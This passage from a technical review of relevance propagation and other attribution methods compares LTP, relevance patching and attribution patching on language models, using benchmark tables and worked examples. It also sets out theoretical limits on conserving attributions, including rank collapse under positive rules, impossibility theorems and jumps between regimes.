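They also measured how much relevance LTP loses, and found that the softmax absorbs about 2.3% per layer, which they call a small proportion. If each loss is a share of the original logit, the total loss over a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B is about 73%, which matches the average residual of 0.73 they report at the inputs. Gradient×Input had a residual of 1.01, as one would expect if its scores summed to almost zero.

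LTP nevertheless ranked words better than Integrated Gradients on all three datasets used with Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 28.09 against 14.57 on factual statements, 74.78 against 61.61 on questions about a passage, and 30.17 against 11.12 on film reviews. Integrated Gradients is complete by design, apart from numerical error, so completeness did not give it an advantage here. The comparison includes no other version of LRP.

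### Relevance patching

Researchers who study a model's internal components can check attributions against a direct intervention. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, replaces the activation of a component with its value from a second prompt, and records the change in the output. It needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often use a faster estimate called attribution patching. This multiplies the change in the component's activation by the gradient of the output:

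$$\hat{c} = \big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} .$$

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes relevance patching (RelP), the method that Arora and colleagues used to find circuits. It replaces the gradient in this formula with an LRP-style one and still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. It treats the normalization denominator and attention weights as constants, and applies the identity rule to smooth activations and the half rule to gates.

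The main test uses sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". Each is paired with a second prompt in which the two names trade roles, so the correct answer is "Tom". The output is the difference between the two names' logits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 such pairs and measured how well each estimate correlated with activation patching in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families.

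For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 and RelP had one of 0.956. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, the running sum that the skip connections carry from layer to layer. Its gains were smaller for attention outputs.

This is a large improvement, but it comes from several rules at once. The half rule cannot be responsible in GPT-2, which has no gated feed-forward layers. The normalization rule is a likely cause, since Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, had earlier blamed LayerNorm for much of attribution patching's error in the residual stream.

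Conservation may not be the reason either. The scores in this test multiply a factor by the difference between two activations, and such scores need not sum to any particular value. Treating the denominator as constant could instead help because patching often barely changes it. The earlier example of an RMSNorm layer followed by $f = 2y_1 + y_2$, with input (1, 7) and output 1.8, illustrates this.

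| Patch | True change in output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector with (7, 1) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Replace only the second entry with 1 | 1.2 | 0.31 | −1.2 |

The first patch keeps the vector's length, so the denominator stays at 5 and RelP is exact. The second patch reduces the denominator from 5 to 1, and RelP's estimate has the wrong sign. The accuracy of this conserving rule therefore depends on how the patch changes the layer.

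Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also searched Pythia-70M for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of more interpretable parts. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP was as faithful as Integrated Gradients without needing that method's ten integration steps, and did somewhat better on circuits made of neurons.

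Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the same kind of task with pairs of sentences, where the scores don't generally sum to the change in output, and with single sentences and a zero baseline, where they sum to the output. RelP found better neuron circuits than Integrated Gradients in both cases, so its advantage does not seem to depend on conservation.

Results also varied by task on the broader benchmark, where RelP and the plain gradient had the same average error. RelP was better on arithmetic and on the harder set of science questions, but worse on the easier set and on another multiple-choice task. Both methods had an error of 0.01 on the task with two names. The benchmark results come from a newer model, Llama 3.1, so they do not contradict the large gain on GPT-2, but they show that it is not general.

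### When attribution patching recovers more

Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with attribution patching on six models. They ranked all attention heads and feed-forward neurons, switched them on in that order, and measured the probability of the correct token relative to the full model. The table gives the average recovery in percent (higher is better). Values can exceed 100 because a partial model may lack components that lower the probability of the correct token.

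| Model | Factual statements: attribution patching | LTP | Two names: attribution patching | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.39 | 123.50 | 84.39 | 86.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 120.80 | 136.45 | 76.30 | 127.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.98 | 105.21 | 32.25 | 54.91 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.69 | 187.56 | 54.06 | 126.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 107.73 | 143.76 | 104.50 | 172.15 |
| GPT-2 Large | 230.65 | 191.11 | 142.03 | 112.31 |

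LTP recovers more than attribution patching in all five models with gated feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 Large, which has no such gates, attribution patching recovers more on both tasks. This is consistent with the idea that doubling at the gates is a main weakness of attribution patching, but GPT-2 also differs from the other models in its normalization, biases and age.

LTP restored GPT-2's original prediction with the fewest components, and attribution patching overtook it only when more of the model was active. A user looking for a very small circuit might therefore still prefer LTP. Ranking attention heads by activation size, a simpler method, also beat LTP on the two-names task in Llama 3.1 (93.07) and Qwen3 (83.11).

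GPT-2 Large is also the model in which attribution patching was almost uncorrelated with activation patching for feed-forward outputs. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. RelP's test compared estimated and true effects for whole layer outputs after swapping in activations from another prompt. LTP's test ranked individual heads and neurons, kept the highest-ranked ones and switched off the rest. Unlike RelP, LTP also sends relevance through the softmax. Neither group ran both methods on the same test.

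In a separate check on Llama 3.1 8B, Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads on 200 examples. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, since about 900 of them hardly affected the output. An attribution method can therefore agree well with interventions even when most of the relevance never reaches the inputs.

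### Positive-weight rules and later layers

Theoretical work explains some of these failures. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) argues that rules based on positive weights can make an explanation almost independent of the network's later layers. An attribution that doesn't depend on the later layers can't be faithful, because those layers help determine which class the network predicts.

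Under the z+ rule, each unit sends non-negative shares of its relevance to the layer below, and repeating this averaging over many layers can remove the differences between classes. Suppose every layer has two units, and each sends 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. If the relevance starts at the first unit, the two units hold 0.7 and 0.3 of it after one layer, but 0.505 and 0.495 after five. If it starts at the second unit, the figures are reversed. The explanations of two classes that start at different units are therefore almost identical after five layers, even though every step conserves relevance.

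Using LRP-0 near the output does not solve the problem if many z+ layers lie below it, since they average out the pattern they receive. Negative shares have the opposite effect. If two units start with relevance 1 and 0, and each layer sends 150% of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below and −50% to the other, the two units hold 16.5 and −15.5 after five layers. The rule keeps the classes distinct but amplifies the difference between them 32-fold.

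Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as it grows longer, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix returns the same pattern for every starting point, up to scale. A real network has finite depth, so the theorem describes a tendency. Among the modified backpropagation methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT produced explanations that depended clearly on the later layers.

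Most of the repairs for gates and recurrences do not meet these assumptions. Signal-take-all passes each signal's relevance straight down, so its matrix has orthogonal columns and does no averaging. The half rule and the constant-coefficient rule are usually used with LRP-0, whose shares can be negative. If all the shares in a stack of recurrent layers were positive, the averaging would return and gradually move relevance toward the first token, because each layer can send relevance only to the same position or an earlier one.

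*Playing the Network Backward* offers a partial reply by comparing the full set of paths that relevance takes through a network, using a measure of distance between probability distributions. When the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones layer by layer, this distance distinguished the trained network from the randomized one even where the heatmaps looked alike. The paths contain information about the later layers that a user who sees only the heatmap doesn't get.

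### Limits on complete attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) objects to completeness itself. It considers methods, such as Integrated Gradients, that are complete and linear, where linear means that the attribution of a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. It proves that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for instance whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

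A case with one input illustrates the problem. Compare these two functions at $x = 1$:

$$f(x) = x , \qquad g(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) .$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are both 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so any complete method with a zero baseline gives the input $x = 1$ a score of 1 for both. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

LRP-0 can distinguish the two functions if the bias keeps its share of the relevance. For $g$, it then gives −1 to the input and 2 to the bias, and the negative score correctly reflects the downward slope. Dropping the bias from the denominator forces the input scores for $g$ to sum to the output, but this restores a score of 1 and hides the slope, which a user would need to know.

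A bias-free ReLU network avoids this problem because, with one positive input, it can only be a straight line through the origin. The repairs for smooth activations and gates reintroduce it. At $x = -3$, a SiLU and the linear function $0.0474x$ both output −0.142. The identity rule gives the input a score of −0.142 in both cases, even though the SiLU is decreasing there and the linear function is increasing. The constant-coefficient rule similarly misses the effect of a token that erases a recurrent memory, giving it a score of zero.

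LRP does not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because its scores depend on how a network computes a function and it does not subtract a baseline output. But the argument for a single input needs only conservation, so the underlying difficulty still applies to LRP. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, and show that evaluating the model repeatedly can then work better than attribution. For example, a user can find out whether a small increase in $x$ raises the output by making the increase and running the model again.

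### Jumps between regimes

A conserving attribution can also change abruptly when the input barely changes. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that, in networks of ReLU and max-pooling units, LRP-0 jumps where a ReLU switches on or off, while the z+ rule remains continuous there. All the rules they consider may jump where a different unit becomes the largest in a max-pooling group.

The function $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which returns the larger of two positive inputs, illustrates both the problem and the drawback of avoiding it.

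| Input | Output | LRP-0 | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.99, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.99, 0.01) |

LRP-0 moves all the relevance from one input to the other after a change of 0.01 in each. The z+ attribution hardly changes, but the rule still gives 99% of the relevance to $x_1$ when $x_2$ is larger. If a programmer writes the same function as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the z+ rule gives (0, 1) at the second point, so its stability here comes from how the network is written, not from the function.

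This result usually doesn't apply to gates and recurrences, because sigmoids, SiLUs and the softplus have no kink. Even if a rule holds their values constant in the backward pass, those values still change smoothly from one input to the next. But a very steep gate can behave almost like a switch.

Jumps are unavoidable in a mixture-of-experts model that sends each input to a single block. Gibaru and Nyiri give an example with the experts $z + 1$ for positive $z$ and $2z - 1$ for negative $z$, where the model's output jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The total of any conserving attribution, including the bias shares, has to jump with the output, so an abrupt change in the scores is faithful to the model in this case.

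They also describe LRP as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one place to another. Conservation constrains the flow of relevance, and a reference specifies how each unit should divide its relevance. LRP-0, the z+ rule and the two-parameter rule all satisfy the same constraint and differ only in the reference. Measuring the distance from the reference separately for each connection gives a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, whose maps on VGG-16 follow edges and textures. The theory does not identify a reference that is faithful in general.

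### Conservation as normalization

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, use conservation mainly to make scores comparable. They assign relevance to whole paths through a network, each with one unit per layer, and require the relevance of all paths to sum to 1. A unit's relevance is the sum of the relevance of all paths through it, much as the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which it occurs.

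The small network from the first section has four paths. Dividing their LRP-0 relevance by the output of 5 gives the following values.

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $x_1$ | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| From $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

Unlike probabilities, these values can be negative or greater than 1, so the result is a signed measure. Xiong and colleagues also define conditional relevance as a ratio. Of the relevance that passes through $h_1$, two thirds comes from $x_1$. For $h_2$, the same calculation gives −0.4/−0.2 = 2, which has no natural interpretation as a proportion. Dividing by the output also fails if the output is zero and reverses every sign if the output is negative.

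The framework handles skip connections by copying the skipped value through each intermediate layer, and recurrent networks by unrolling them into one layer per step. Any conserving rule for gates or recurrences could therefore supply the path scores. The equal-share rule could too, since giving every path the same relevance also satisfies the definition. The framework defines what a score measures and makes scores comparable across layers, but their faithfulness still depends on the propagation rule.

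*Playing the Network Backward* interprets conservation as a property of moves in a game. Two players move backward from the output, and at each unit the player whose turn it is chooses which lower unit to visit next. The probabilities of the possible moves sum to 1, so relevance disappears only when a path ends at a bias or the stabilizer. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, which changes the sign of the path's contribution. For ReLU networks, one version of the game gives the gradient and another the two-parameter LRP rule.

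The second version has a temperature that controls how strongly players favour large contributions. At a temperature of 1, it matches LRP exactly. At a lower temperature, relevance concentrates on the strongest paths. At a very high temperature, players choose almost evenly among the available units, as in the equal-share rule. The probabilities sum to 1 at every temperature, so conservation can't be used to choose one.

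The game's treatment of fixed attention weights would also work for signal-take-all gates and constant recurrence coefficients, because the layer that remains in both cases is linear. The half rule would need an extra move in which a player chooses between the two factors of a product with equal probability. The paper's theorems do not cover that case.
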